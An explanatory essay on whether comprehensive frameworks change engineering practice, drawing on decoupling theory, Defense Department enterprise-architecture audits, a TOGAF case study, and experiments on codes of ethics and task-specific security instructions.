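# Do comprehensive AI safety frameworks change what engineering teams actually do?

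## What would it mean for a framework to change engineering work?

A comprehensive framework is a document that sets out the steps, roles, records and rules for a kind of work across a whole organisation. It is broader than everyday engineering tools such as a coding standard, which covers one programming language, or a test script, which covers one program. Because a framework applies to everyone from the board to the newest developer, it has to be general enough to fit projects that nobody has started yet. Large organisations adopted such documents for their computer systems in the 1990s. Technology companies began writing them for artificial intelligence around 2018, and since 2023 the companies that build the most capable models have written them for severe risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

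A framework's quality is a poor guide to its effect on engineering work, because a team may work just as it did before under a good framework but change a great deal after adopting a mediocre one. To learn the effect, we have to look at what people do after their organisation adopts the framework.

### Four kinds of framework

Enterprise architecture (EA) is the practice of describing an organisation's business processes and computer systems together in order to plan changes to them. An EA framework is a published general method that an organisation can use to draw up its own architecture. John Zachman, then at IBM, published the best-known early example in 1987. It is a grid whose rows stand for the people who need a description of the business, from planner to builder, and whose columns stand for questions such as what, how and where. US federal agencies and the Defense Department later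 wrote their own frameworks. The Open Group, a standards consortium, publishes TOGAF, in which architects work through a cycle of phases, from agreeing on a vision to controlling the projects that carry it out.

AI ethics principles are short public statements of the values a company promises to respect in its AI products, typically fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, treats principles as precursors to policies, which prescribe concrete actions. Companies built responsible AI (RAI) programmes to turn these principles into policies, working on areas such as the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI products. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes companies hiring social scientists and engineers for this work and releasing software toolkits for checking a model's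 fairness.

General AI risk standards come from public bodies and standards organisations, and they apply to a bank's credit model as much as to a chatbot. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023. It covers a company's procedures (who is responsible, who reviews what, how often) and leaves most technical choices to the company. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets it.

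A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy for severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed. The typical clause is an if-then commitment. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use weapons of mass destruction, the developer must strengthen its security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time. The "if" part is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards.

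These policies vary more than their shared vocabulary suggests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a research group that helped originate the idea, compared the twelve policies companies had published by March 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting deployment and seven gave conditions for halting development. Only one of the nine elements METR looked for, a provision for updating the policy, appeared in all twelve.

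### Four levels of uptake

The claim that a company has "adopted" a framework is vague, so it helps to separate four levels of uptake: endorsed, documented, performed and decisive. In a hypothetical case, a company that sells an AI model adopts a rule that staff must test, before every release, whether the model gives an untrained person help that works in breaking into a hospital's computer network.

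The rule is *endorsed* once the company announces it. An observer sees a page on the company's website and perhaps a speech by the chief executive, but the engineers may not have read either.

At the *documented* level, an observer with access to the release files can find paperwork, such as a signed and dated hazard-test form for each model. If the forms for three successive models share the same wording, including the same typing error, people may have copied them from one model to the next.

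When the rule is *performed*, somebody runs the test. This leaves a different kind of evidence, all dated before the release: logs of questions and replies, a bill for computing time, and two weeks in a security specialist's calendar. Paperwork is an unreliable sign that the test was run, because a team may file the form without running the test, and a careful team may run the test and never file the form.

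The rule becomes *decisive* when the test result changes a design, a release or a budget. For example, a test might show that the model gives useful help to intruders, and engineers might delay the release by three weeks to add a filter. To establish this, an observer needs the release date planned before the test, the actual date, and a record showing that the test result caused the delay.

Suppose that eleven models in a row pass the test. The files would look the same whether the managers would have stopped a dangerous release or overruled the testers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the rule constrains the managers until a model fails or a test forces an expensive change.

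In the neighbouring field of AI ethics, people often do work that doesn't affect any decisions. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80 per cent had made recommendations that their clients did not implement. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who did ethics work at technology companies. Many had made reviews and documentation a normal part of product release, but product teams often kept to the direction they had already chosen.

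### Decoupling

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily work, or between that work and the policy's purpose. The classic account is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Meyer and Rowan asked why organisations kept adding formal structures (departments, rules, programmes) that did so little to coordinate work. Researchers had repeatedly found that staff broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented, contrary to the standard theory that organisations build these structures because they coordinate work efficiently.

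Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy. A society comes to share beliefs about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. An organisation with them attracts money and trust, and one without them looks negligent, regardless of how they affect its work. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which a company must put up to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces it.

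Society's rules are general and technical jobs are particular, so a rule that everyone regards as proper will often suit a specific job badly. Following it strictly would make the organisation less efficient, but openly refusing to follow it would damage the organisation's legitimacy. The organisation therefore keeps the formal structure for display and lets the work proceed separately. It also avoids close inspection, which would expose the gap between the two. In Meyer and Rowan's account, hospitals count patients treated and try to ignore cure rates. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees accept credentials and vague goals at face value, which is easier than checking.

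Meyer and Rowan thought that the good faith inside decoupled organisations was "in no way fraudulent", and that committed staff worked hard backstage to make things come out right. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse. They expected more decoupling where output is hard to appraise, as in schools, and less where buyers can easily judge it, because survival then depends on efficiency rather than ceremony. AI safety is close to schooling in this respect, because much of its output is the absence of disasters.

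The 1977 paper presents a theory and suggests ways to test it. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac measured the gap between policy and practice. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large US corporations were under pressure to show that they kept their managers in check, and many adopted programmes to buy back their own shares. Over the six years Westphal and Zajac studied, some firms carried out their programmes, while at others the programmes remained largely symbolic. Buybacks are unusually good for studying this gap because a researcher can compare the plan with the money spent, whereas few AI policies come with a comparable figure.

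*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that researchers had focused on the gap between policy and practice and so missed a more common and more serious gap between means and ends. In this second gap, people do what the policy prescribes but its purpose goes unmet. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nestlé, which put real effort into a system to monitor and remedy child labour in its supply chain, including local training. Many years later, the system had still not substantially reduced child labour on cocoa farms.

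In the invented company, there is a policy–practice gap if staff sign the form and skip the test. If they run the test faithfully, and even delay releases over it, but its questions have little to do with what a real intruder would ask, the gap is a means–ends one. The rule can then affect release decisions without making anyone safer.

Pressure for transparency brings monitoring, which makes it harder to skip the work but does much less to ensure that the work achieves anything. Where the work is done but doesn't achieve its purpose, there is a means–ends gap. Bromley and Powell expected organisations with such a gap to grow more complicated inside, to keep reforming themselves and to divert resources from their core goals. They thought these gaps most likely where outcomes are hard to measure, where insiders champion an outside cause and where the demands on the organisation are fragmented.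 Ali and colleagues judged that AI ethics fits this description well.

Athanasopoulou and colleagues compared four multinationals, using 81 interviews, company documents and press reports. The two companies with small means–ends gaps found out what was happening at each site and adapted their practices to it. The two with large gaps standardised their practices across the company. The sample is small, and the researchers judged success largely by what managers and intended beneficiaries perceived. Still, standardisation was associated with worse results, which is awkward for anyone who favours one framework for a whole company, since uniformity is much of what a comprehensive framework is for.

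### Why uptake is hard to measure

Surveys are the easiest way to count adopters, but they mostly measure endorsement. *A View from DC*, a column from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, cites a finding from Stanford University's annual AI Index that the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24 to 11 per cent in 2025. The Index also cites a McKinsey survey that scores companies' responsible AI work from 1 to 4, where 2 means that a company is still integrating its practices and 3 means that all the necessary practices are in place. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the global average for 2025 was 2.3. So although nearly nine in ten businesses had a policy, the typical company was still some way short of fully carrying one out.

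Published documents can also understate what companies do. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation examined almost 3,000 companies for a report on responsible AI, and Thomson Reuters reports that 72 per cent of companies conduct no AI impact assessments. The analysis drew on publicly available information, supplemented by companies' survey responses, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. A company that assesses its systems but keeps the results to itself could easily be counted among the 72 per cent.

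Outsiders have to rely mostly on the published record to judge what frontier labs do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the labs' documents on 65 criteria but warns that commitments may not translate into practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. It calls for auditors to have access to governance records, training processes, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. Auditors would need roughly that much access to see whether a lab performs its tests and acts on the results. No standardised external audit of compliance existed when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out.

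Interviews get closer to daily work, but participants are hard to recruit. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to obtain 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The people who do talk may not be typical, and they report their own efforts from memory.

### The counterfactual problem

Even if an observer overcomes these obstacles and establishes that the invented company ran its hazard test before every release, the framework may have changed nothing. Perhaps the head of security had insisted on the test for years, and the framework only recorded what the team already did. Or perhaps a large customer demanded it. Careful companies may also adopt frameworks sooner, which would make adopters look safer than other companies even if the frameworks had no effect.

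The same doubt applies to cases that look decisive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers applied heightened safeguards in 2025 because new models had triggered early warnings or because further testing might show that they had crossed a threshold. But a lab worried enough about biological weapons to write a threshold might have added safeguards anyway, and we lack a comparison with a lab that had the same worries but no framework. It is also possible to underestimate a framework's effect. If managers drop a risky project early because they know it would fail the test, the framework has had a large effect that does not appear in the test records.

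Comparing divisions with and without a rule helps estimate the rule's effect. Suppose a company requires all 20 teams in one division to test for a hazard, and the number that do so rises from 14 the year before to 20 the year after, an increase of six. If the number also rose from 14 to 18 in a similar division without the rule, four of the six teams would probably have started testing anyway, and the rule accounts for about two.

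The most convincing design would randomly assign teams to work with or without the framework, then compare the tests they run and the releases they change. Researchers almost never manage this. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, of which 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and only two used controlled experiments. The next best design is to introduce the framework in different divisions at different times. If one division gets the rule in January and another in July, and testing rises in each just after its own date, an industry-wide change in attitudes is a poor explanation. Withdrawn rules are also informative, because work that continues unchanged after a company drops a rule probably never depended on it.

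When there is no comparable company, the best available evidence that a framework changed a company's work is the written record of a disagreement. The record would include a dated release plan, a bad test result, an objection to delaying from someone with the power to release anyway, and a decision to delay that cites the framework's rule as the reason. The more the company lost by delaying, the harder it is to believe that it would have delayed without the rule.

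## What became of enterprise architecture frameworks?

Organisations have tried enterprise architecture frameworks for decades, much longer than they have tried AI governance frameworks. Government auditors with access to internal records and staff have tracked one attempt, at the US Defense Department, for more than 20 years. The frameworks have done well commercially. The Open Group's *The TOGAF® Standard* reports that nearly 150,000 people hold a TOGAF certificate. The evidence that architects work the way the frameworks prescribe is far weaker, and much of the available evidence suggests that they don't.

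### From IBM to TOGAF

Many people date the field from Zachman's grid of 1987. In *Enterprise architecture frameworks*, the independent researcher Kotusev starts earlier, with Business Systems Planning (BSP), a method IBM introduced in the 1960s. BSP's planners worked from the top of a company down, in formal steps, and described its information systems in diagrams and matrices. Consultancies sold similar methods, such as Arthur Andersen's Method/1. Researchers still disagree about the starting point, and Kotusev (2017), who reviewed 1,075 publications, notes that some authors prefer PRISM, a framework from 1986, and others Zachman.

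Zachman had promoted BSP as a marketing specialist at IBM. He reasoned that information systems should have a standard set of drawings, as complex products in construction and manufacturing do. His grid sorts the drawings but gives no procedure for making or using them. Steven Spewak supplied a procedure, rooted in BSP, in a 1992 book on enterprise architecture planning. His method contributed to the Federal Enterprise Architecture Framework (FEAF), which a council of US government chief information officers published in 1999. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 had already required every federal agency's chief information officer to develop an architecture.

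The Defense Department's own framework, the Technical Architecture Framework for Information Management (TAFIM), became the basis for the first version of TOGAF in 1995, according to the trade publication ADTmag (2013). The department later cancelled TAFIM. A guide that Kotusev quotes gives likely reasons: it cost a great deal, the architecture was close to obsolete by the time anyone finished it, and business managers usually couldn't understand the result. In 1998 the department told its components to use a different framework, C4ISR, and in 2003 it replaced that with the Department of Defense Architecture Framework (DoDAF).

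Kotusev argues that a framework descended from failed methods can't represent best practice. Ancestry alone doesn't prove much, since later authors can repair earlier mistakes. His argument depends on whether they kept the procedure that had failed, and an independent source partly supports him on that point. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, described several of these frameworks in an appendix to its *DOD Business Systems Modernization* (2005). Their vocabulary and models differed, but they consistently called for descriptions of the organisation as it is and as it should become, and a plan for getting from one to the other.

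### Five steps, and where they fail

A hypothetical insurance company has 300 computer programs. Its architects first document the present and discover that four programs each store customers' addresses. They then describe a target in which one database stores them all. They list the gaps between the two: three address stores to retire and 40 other programs to reconnect. They draw a roadmap that spreads those changes over five years, and project teams carry it out. The approach is appealing because it exposes duplication that the company pays for every year and that no project manager would have noticed from inside a single project.

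The documentation produced in the first step goes out of date while the architects are still writing it. If they need 18 months to document all 300 programs, and a quarter of the programs change materially each year, nearly a fifth of the entries will be wrong by the time they finish. Keeping the documentation accurate then means revisiting about 75 programs a year indefinitely. The target architecture also goes out of date, because it depends on guesses about what the business will want in five years.

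Even accurate documents can have no effect. If the insurer's budget committee picks projects from business cases every November without seeing the roadmap, it will fund a fifth address store as readily as it funded the other four. A critic of the C4ISR framework, whom Kotusev quotes, thought the Defense Department had made this mistake. Its architects expected the people who ran the systems to use the architecture once it was built, but few did.

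Researchers reported these problems before most of today's frameworks existed. In 1992, Goodhue and colleagues examined nine organisations that had tried BSP or similar methods, and called for companies to fundamentally rethink how they plan information systems. Kotusev found the same complaints in the literature on each later generation of methods: the documents cost too much to produce and maintain, they were too abstract or out of date to use, and the planners worked apart from everyone else. Even Spewak, who had reason to be optimistic, admitted that the vast majority of enterprises attempting this kind of planning did not succeed.

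The US government repeated the experiment on a larger scale. By 2006 federal agencies had reported spending $836 million on developing architectures. Official assessments placed most agencies no higher than the second of five maturity stages, at which an agency is still building the foundations for managing an architecture. Paul Brubaker, one of the main drafters of the Clinger-Cohen Act, complained of "unusable shelfware", meaning products that an organisation buys but doesn't use. Vivek Kundra, as federal chief information officer, said that new technology had made the architects' documents out of date by the time they finished them. Kotusev collected these verdicts to argue against the frameworks, so they are not a fair sample of opinion, and the Defense Department audits are better evidence.

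### The Defense Department's architecture

In 2001 GAO recommended that the department develop an enterprise architecture to guide its spending on business systems, which handle work such as accounting, personnel and logistics. The department reported about 4,200 of these systems. Several often did the same job, and staff entered the same data into more than one. GAO's later criticism came after it had promoted architectures for years.

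By July 2005 the department had spent almost four years and about $318 million, and GAO concluded that it still lacked an effective architecture programme. The latest versions of the architecture did not describe the department's current systems or include a plan for moving to new ones. The existing documents were inconsistent with one another. One of the bodies in charge had met four times in four years, and another had left the armed services out of its deliberations.

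Kotusev takes this as proof that the frameworks don't work, whereas GAO blamed poor management. Both readings fit the facts. The department's experience shows that an organisation can fail to complete the method's five steps even with ample money and orders from Congress. The department had not completed the first step (describing the present) or the fourth (the roadmap), so we can't infer from this case what happens when an organisation completes all five.

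Congress also gave the architecture a gate, a point where work must stop until a named person or body approves it. Few frameworks have had stronger formal control over a budget. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2005, the department could not commit money to a business system costing more than $1 million until officials had certified that it complied with the architecture and a review board had approved the certification.

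In practice, most systems passed the gate on thin evidence. In its 2013 audit, *DOD Business Systems Modernization*, GAO put total spending on the architecture at $379 million or more and judged that the architecture had done little to guide or constrain investment. That year the department reviewed and certified more than 1,200 systems, with $6.8 billion in funding, without validating individual programmes' claims that they complied. The following year's audit, *Defense Business Systems* (2014), recorded a further round of 1,173 systems and $6.4 billion. Examining those systems one by one would have meant clearing between four and five every working day, and GAO again found that the reviews behind the certifications needed improvement.

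The same law required programmes to streamline the underlying business process before paying for software to support it. The department reported that in the 2013 round programmes had done this properly for only about 41 per cent of systems. In the next round, officials said that only two systems had won approval without a complete statement that the work had been done. The change probably came more from filling in forms than from redesigning several hundred processes in one year.

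GAO's *DOD Business Systems Modernization* (2015) surveyed the department's 24 portfolio managers, who each oversee a group of systems such as the Navy's financial ones. All 24 replied. Half thought the architecture was effective in helping the department comply with the law. Only three (13 per cent) thought it was effective in constraining which systems the department built, and 71 per cent reported at most some financial benefit. They most often named a hard-to-use compliance tool (79 per cent) and frequent changes to the architecture (75 per cent) as obstacles. Some added that the architecture was overwhelming to review and unconnected to the rest of the year's work.

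The managers' low ratings of the architecture don't look like general resentment of paperwork, though people surveyed about a rule might mark it down simply because it gets in their way. The same managers gave better ratings to the streamlining requirement, which the same law imposed. On streamlining, 63 per cent thought the department's efforts were effective in making processes efficient, and one manager gave those efforts part of the credit for cutting a portfolio from 147 systems to 13.

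The architecture sometimes changed decisions. One manager credited it with a single military housing system that replaced several others and saved $10 million a year. Another reported $11.5 million in savings from retiring 48 property and finance systems. Officials in the office that ran the architecture said its reviews had helped stop two proposed systems because existing ones could already do the work. They offered these as examples, not a full count, but two refusals are very few compared with more than a thousand approvals a year.

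The department later applied its compliance check to fewer systems and made it stricter. Guidance from 2017 exempted systems expected to cost less than $50 million. By September 2019 the department could show GAO that it checked compliance statements and required programmes to correct faulty ones within 90 days to have their funding certified. GAO's *Business Systems Modernization* reported that, as of November 2019, the department had not yet implemented eight of 12 earlier recommendations. In 2015 GAO had asked the department to use the managers' survey to improve the architecture, and in April 2026 the department published a guidebook on developing and applying the architecture. As of August 2026 GAO rated that recommendation only partially addressed, because the department had not shown how or when the planned improvements would be incorporated into the architecture.

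### A university that "uses" TOGAF

The Defense Department tried to produce most of what its framework prescribed. Kotusev (2018), in *TOGAF-based Enterprise Architecture Practice*, examined a pseudonymous Australian university that adopted a framework but then departed from it. The university was large, with about 500 IT staff. Kotusev conducted nine interviews, three of them with the director of architecture, and had full access to an internal archive, from which he analysed more than 200 documents, so he could check what people told him against what they had written.

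The university employed 20 architects, most of them TOGAF-certified, and named TOGAF as its key guiding framework. Kotusev compared the framework's main recommendations with what the architects did.

| TOGAF recommendation | Adopted? | What the university did |
|---|---|---|
| Four domains: business, data, applications, technology | Yes, with changes | Kept four similar domains and added client computing and security |
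| Architecture Development Method, the cycle of phases at TOGAF's core | No | Ran five processes of its own, from finding out what departments need to building the systems |
| Architecture content framework, a model of the documents to produce | No | Wrote ten types of document of its own |
| Enterprise continuum, a scheme for classifying reusable designs | No | Had no equivalent |
| Reference models | In part | Kept an adapted list of approved technologies |
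| Architecture capability framework, on running an architecture team | No | Used its own governance and maturity models |
| Terminology | No | Used its own terms, apart from common ones and two that some architects borrowed |
| Other advice | Some | Used architecture principles and patterns |

The director confirmed this, saying "we do not use very much of TOGAF at all." A solution architect with a TOGAF certificate said that nobody anywhere really followed it, and that a team following it too rigidly would never finish anything.

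In the university's own practice, five engagement managers visited the departments with roadmaps of their systems and asked what they needed and what they had stopped using. For each proposed project, an architect sketched a design detailed enough to estimate the cost, and a senior architect had to approve the sketch. Once a year, a committee of top executives chose which projects to fund. Architects then wrote full designs for those projects, and a senior architect reviewed each design before anyone built it. Architects wasted scarce time sketching projects that the committee never funded, but most of the documents had a known reader with a decision to make.

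On the four levels of uptake, the university had endorsed TOGAF and gone little further, while the practice its architects had invented themselves was decisive, because it shaped budgets and designs. On a questionnaire about whether it used TOGAF, the university would have answered yes, and readers would have credited the framework with the architects' own work.

Kotusev goes further and calls TOGAF's influence negligible. He argues that even the parts the university kept, such as the four domains and the use of principles, predate TOGAF. The ideas are older, but that doesn't show where these architects learned them. Most had studied for the TOGAF exam, and the director credited TOGAF with the division into domains. Training may also have shaped how the architects thought in ways the documents don't show. The narrower finding, that the university ignored TOGAF's core method, is well supported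 because the director's and the architect's accounts match the documents.

### What the usage figures are worth

In 2016 The Open Group claimed that 80 per cent of the Global 50, a list of the world's largest companies, and 60 per cent of the Fortune 500 used TOGAF. The claim may be true if companies count as users without following TOGAF's core method. In a column for the British Computer Society, Kotusev drew on studies of more than two dozen companies, two of them on The Open Group's list of users, and reported never having seen or heard of one that really followed that method. An earlier survey by other researchers found that none of 18 companies applied a framework without adapting it.

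Newer figures don't settle whether anyone follows TOGAF. A CIO.com article, *What is TOGAF* (2026), still relied on the 2016 percentages. The *State of Enterprise Architecture 2024* (2024) survey had more than 500 participants, but it was designed to assess enterprise architecture in general: how mature participants' practices were, whether those practices supported change projects, and how engaged other staff were.

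About 1,000 people held a TOGAF certificate in 2006 and nearly 9,000 by the start of 2009, according to ADTmag. The Open Group's *TOGAF® 9 Certification Passes 100,000 Milestone* (June 2020) reported that the total had passed 100,000. Kotusev estimated from exam fees that The Open Group had earned at least $23 million from the first 52,000 or so, before any income from courses, books and conferences. Zachman acquired an institute that sells training and certificates in the federal framework. Many employers require a TOGAF certificate, which gives architects a reason to take the exam whether or not they intend to apply what they learn. The certificate is evidence about a person's knowledge, whereas certification under an AI standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 at least involves an auditor looking at the organisation.

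The critics' numbers are loose too. Kotusev cites four estimates, all from 2007 to 2010, of the share of companies that fail to get the benefits they expected from enterprise architecture: 40 per cent, 66 per cent, 80 per cent and more than 90 per cent. He doesn't say how each author defined failure or which companies they counted. The estimates vary so widely that they probably measure different things, and none is safe to quote as a failure rate. They also cover architecture programmes in general, including those that followed no published framework.

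Kotusev also has an interest in the outcome, because he works as a consultant and has written a book that offers a rival account of how enterprise architecture works. In his columns he calls the frameworks a fad, useless at best and harmful at worst, but in his academic paper he concedes that a study of one organisation can't answer most of the questions it raises. His best argument for generalising from that case is that he found no real example, among the 1,075 publications he reviewed, in which TOGAF's specific recommendations had proved useful. Some members of The Open Group also reported in 2009 that they had asked it for worked examples and received none. Companies often keep such examples private, so their absence from the literature isn't proof. But the argument doesn't depend on trusting Kotusev, because a single well-documented success would refute it, and The Open Group has had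 a strong commercial reason to publish one.

### The toolkit defence

TOGAF's supporters respond that it is a toolkit, which each organisation should tailor to its own needs. Leonard Fehskens, then a vice-president of The Open Group, told ADTmag that it brought together "stuff that has worked for a lot of people". The university's certified architect remembered his TOGAF instructor similarly advising people to strike out the things they don't do and change the things they do differently. This position is reasonable, because no method written for banks, ministries and universities alike will fit any of them exactly, and an organisation can benefit from using only part of one.

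Kotusev replies that the TOGAF manual describes the framework differently. It presents TOGAF as a detailed method with supporting tools and puts the cycle of phases at its core. Version 9, from 2009, ranked the contents by importance and stated that without the mandatory parts the framework "would not be recognizably TOGAF". It ranked the phases and the prescribed documents among the essential parts. Version 9.1, from 2011, removed the ranking, which had been the only official test of whether an adapted TOGAF was still TOGAF.

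Kotusev also objects that the manual tells architects to adapt the method without explaining how, a criticism that an independent comparison of architecture methods also made in 2010. He likens this to advising someone to eat soup with a fork or any other instrument, which recommends a tool that doesn't work and gives no help in choosing another. The instruction to adapt also puts the framework beyond criticism, because TOGAF can be credited when a company changes everything and does well, while a failure can be blamed on poor tailoring.

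His textual points apply to versions 9 and 9.1, and The Open Group says that the standard is constantly evolving. He also grants that architects find some pieces of TOGAF useful, though different architects pick different pieces, so it has some value as a reference book. But the toolkit defence allows an organisation to depart from TOGAF and still count as a user, so we learn less from hearing that 80 per cent of the largest companies use it.

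### What architects achieve without following a framework

None of this means that enterprise architecture itself is a waste of money. Kotusev recommends *Enterprise Architecture as Strategy*, a 2006 book by Ross, Weill and Robertson. He reports that they found business-focused architectures very useful and detailed technical ones nearly useless.

Later researchers have tried to explain where the benefits come from. *How enterprise architecture leads to organisational benefits* (Tamm, Seddon and Shanks, 2022), which draws on 22 expert interviews and two in-depth case studies, argues that benefits depend on how well architects serve the rest of the organisation. Architects can help, for example, by giving managers a clear process and objective information for decisions about information systems. *Achieving benefits with enterprise architecture* (Shanks, Gloet and colleagues, 2018) likewise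 attributes the value to the advice architects can give rather than to the architecture itself. This fits the Australian university, where the documents mattered because architects brought them to particular decisions. It also helps explain the Defense Department case, in which managers described an architecture that was separate from their other work.

The evidence for these benefits is fairly weak. Tamm and colleagues were building a theory, and their experts presumably believe in the field. Shanks and colleagues describe the business value of enterprise architecture as hard to demonstrate. *Delivering Business Value Through Enterprise Architecture* cites anecdotal evidence that architecture teams are often funded because of what current managers believe rather than because of demonstrated results. When Tiitinen, Nurmi and Seppänen surveyed people involved with enterprise architecture in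 Finland, they found only moderate agreement that it brought benefits. Dang (2018), in *Enterprise Architecture in the Public Sector*, studied four cases in Vietnamese local government and ministries. The background to that study was that organisations adopt architecture but put it to use extremely slowly and show few signs of success. None of this work compares similar organisations with and without architects.

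Opinion of enterprise architects has recently improved. Forrester, which sells research and advice to technology managers, reports in *Enterprise Architects Have Stepped Out Of The Ivory Tower* that the share of digital and IT professionals who said architects add value rose from 35 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2025. It attributes the rise to architects solving business problems instead of perfecting abstract models. Forrester's *Enterprise Architecture Has Never Been Stronger* reports that the share of organisations with a named architecture unit has climbed from 46 to 69 per cent. Agreement that architecture is essential rose from 67 to 77 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Many professionals seem to regard architecture as something a proper organisation must have without being convinced that architects add value, as Meyer and Rowan would have expected.

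## Do written ethics principles change developers' decisions?

Researchers have found little sign that general ethics principles change developers' decisions, though a short instruction about a particular task can. They can test this directly by showing a code of ethics to some developers and not to others. A code on its own depends on individual developers to read it, remember it and decide differently because of it, whereas an organisation that adopts an enterprise architecture framework usually hires architects to apply it.

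### An experiment with the ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018 for the first time since 1992. The ACM intends the code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it does, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

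Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text.

Everyone then responded to the same 11 scenarios, seven drawn from problems that programmers had posted on an online forum and four from an earlier study of corporate codes. In one, the developer could copy data onto a personal hard drive to work at home or stay late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an inspection. Participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

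The code made no statistically significant difference on any scenario, for students or professionals. On the Volkswagen scenario, the published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have written the cheating software, as would 21 of the 56 who didn't. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals said ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

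### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable effect. Suppose half the professionals in the control group would pick a given option. By a standard calculation, the shift caused by the code would have had to be about 27 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For the students, it would have had to be about 35 points. If the code changed the answer of one professional in ten, the experiment had less than a 20% chance of detecting the change, and a reliable test for an effect that size would have needed nearly 400 people in each group.

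On one question about intellectual property, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code of ethics chose the first option, compared with 50 per cent of those who didn't. The difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many scenarios. It was probably due to chance, because students showed no such gap on the same question (45 and 47 per cent).

The experiment therefore makes a dramatic effect unlikely but does not rule out a modest one, which would still matter across millions of developers. The control group was also told that the company valued ethics, so the comparison shows only how much the code's wording adds to that one-line appeal, which may itself have influenced both groups. In addition, participants only reported what they would do.

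*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the experiment alongside several others to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. But the wider evidence is more mixed. McNamara and colleagues themselves list six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code of ethics was present, and two that found no effect.

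The researchers also tested whether knowing about a scandal from the news affects decisions. None of the 19 students who later mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had agreed to write the cheating software, but 12 of the other 44 had. A memorable disaster may influence developers more than a list of principles does. But the students weren't randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

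### Specific instructions work better

Other experiments have tried different kinds of text, and several had people do actual programming. In one series, participants programmed password storage. A careful developer adds a random value to each password and scrambles the result so that it is hard to reverse, which keeps someone who steals the database from reading the passwords. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), the researchers told half the participants that the study was about secure storage and the other half that it was about the usability of programming tools. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues report in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* that none of the students in these early studies stored passwords securely without an explicit prompt.

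AI assistants have changed how people program since then, so Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with 21 students and 80 freelance developers in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*. Some participants received one extra sentence: "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely." Among the freelancers, security instructions significantly improved the code, and also telling them to use an AI tool did not weaken the effect. Without a security instruction, many participants accepted whatever the assistant produced and often neglected security. The student sessions date from 2023, and a current assistant might well store passwords safely without a security instruction.

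The sentence about passwords specified the task and the desired result, and it came from the people who had set the work. A developer who ignored it would have handed in a faulty product. With the ACM code, participants had to work out what it required in each scenario. The experiments measured different things, so we can't compare their effect sizes, but it is plausible that developers act more readily on a text that reads like a requirement.

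Specific advice can still fail if it is hard to follow. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) randomly divided about 400 machine learning engineers, most of them at a university bootcamp, into four groups. All had to write a program that predicted people's mathematics scores from details in a job application. Three groups trained their programs on a skewed sample, which tends to produce biased predictions. The first got no help, the second got a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the third got the reminder plus a jargon-free paper on correcting for skewed samples. The fourth group got better data.

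The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, and barely reduced bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most who received it didn't understand it, so that group's programs were worse overall than those of engineers who got only the reminder. Better data helped most. About a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder when they had good data, though no statement of principles had asked them to.

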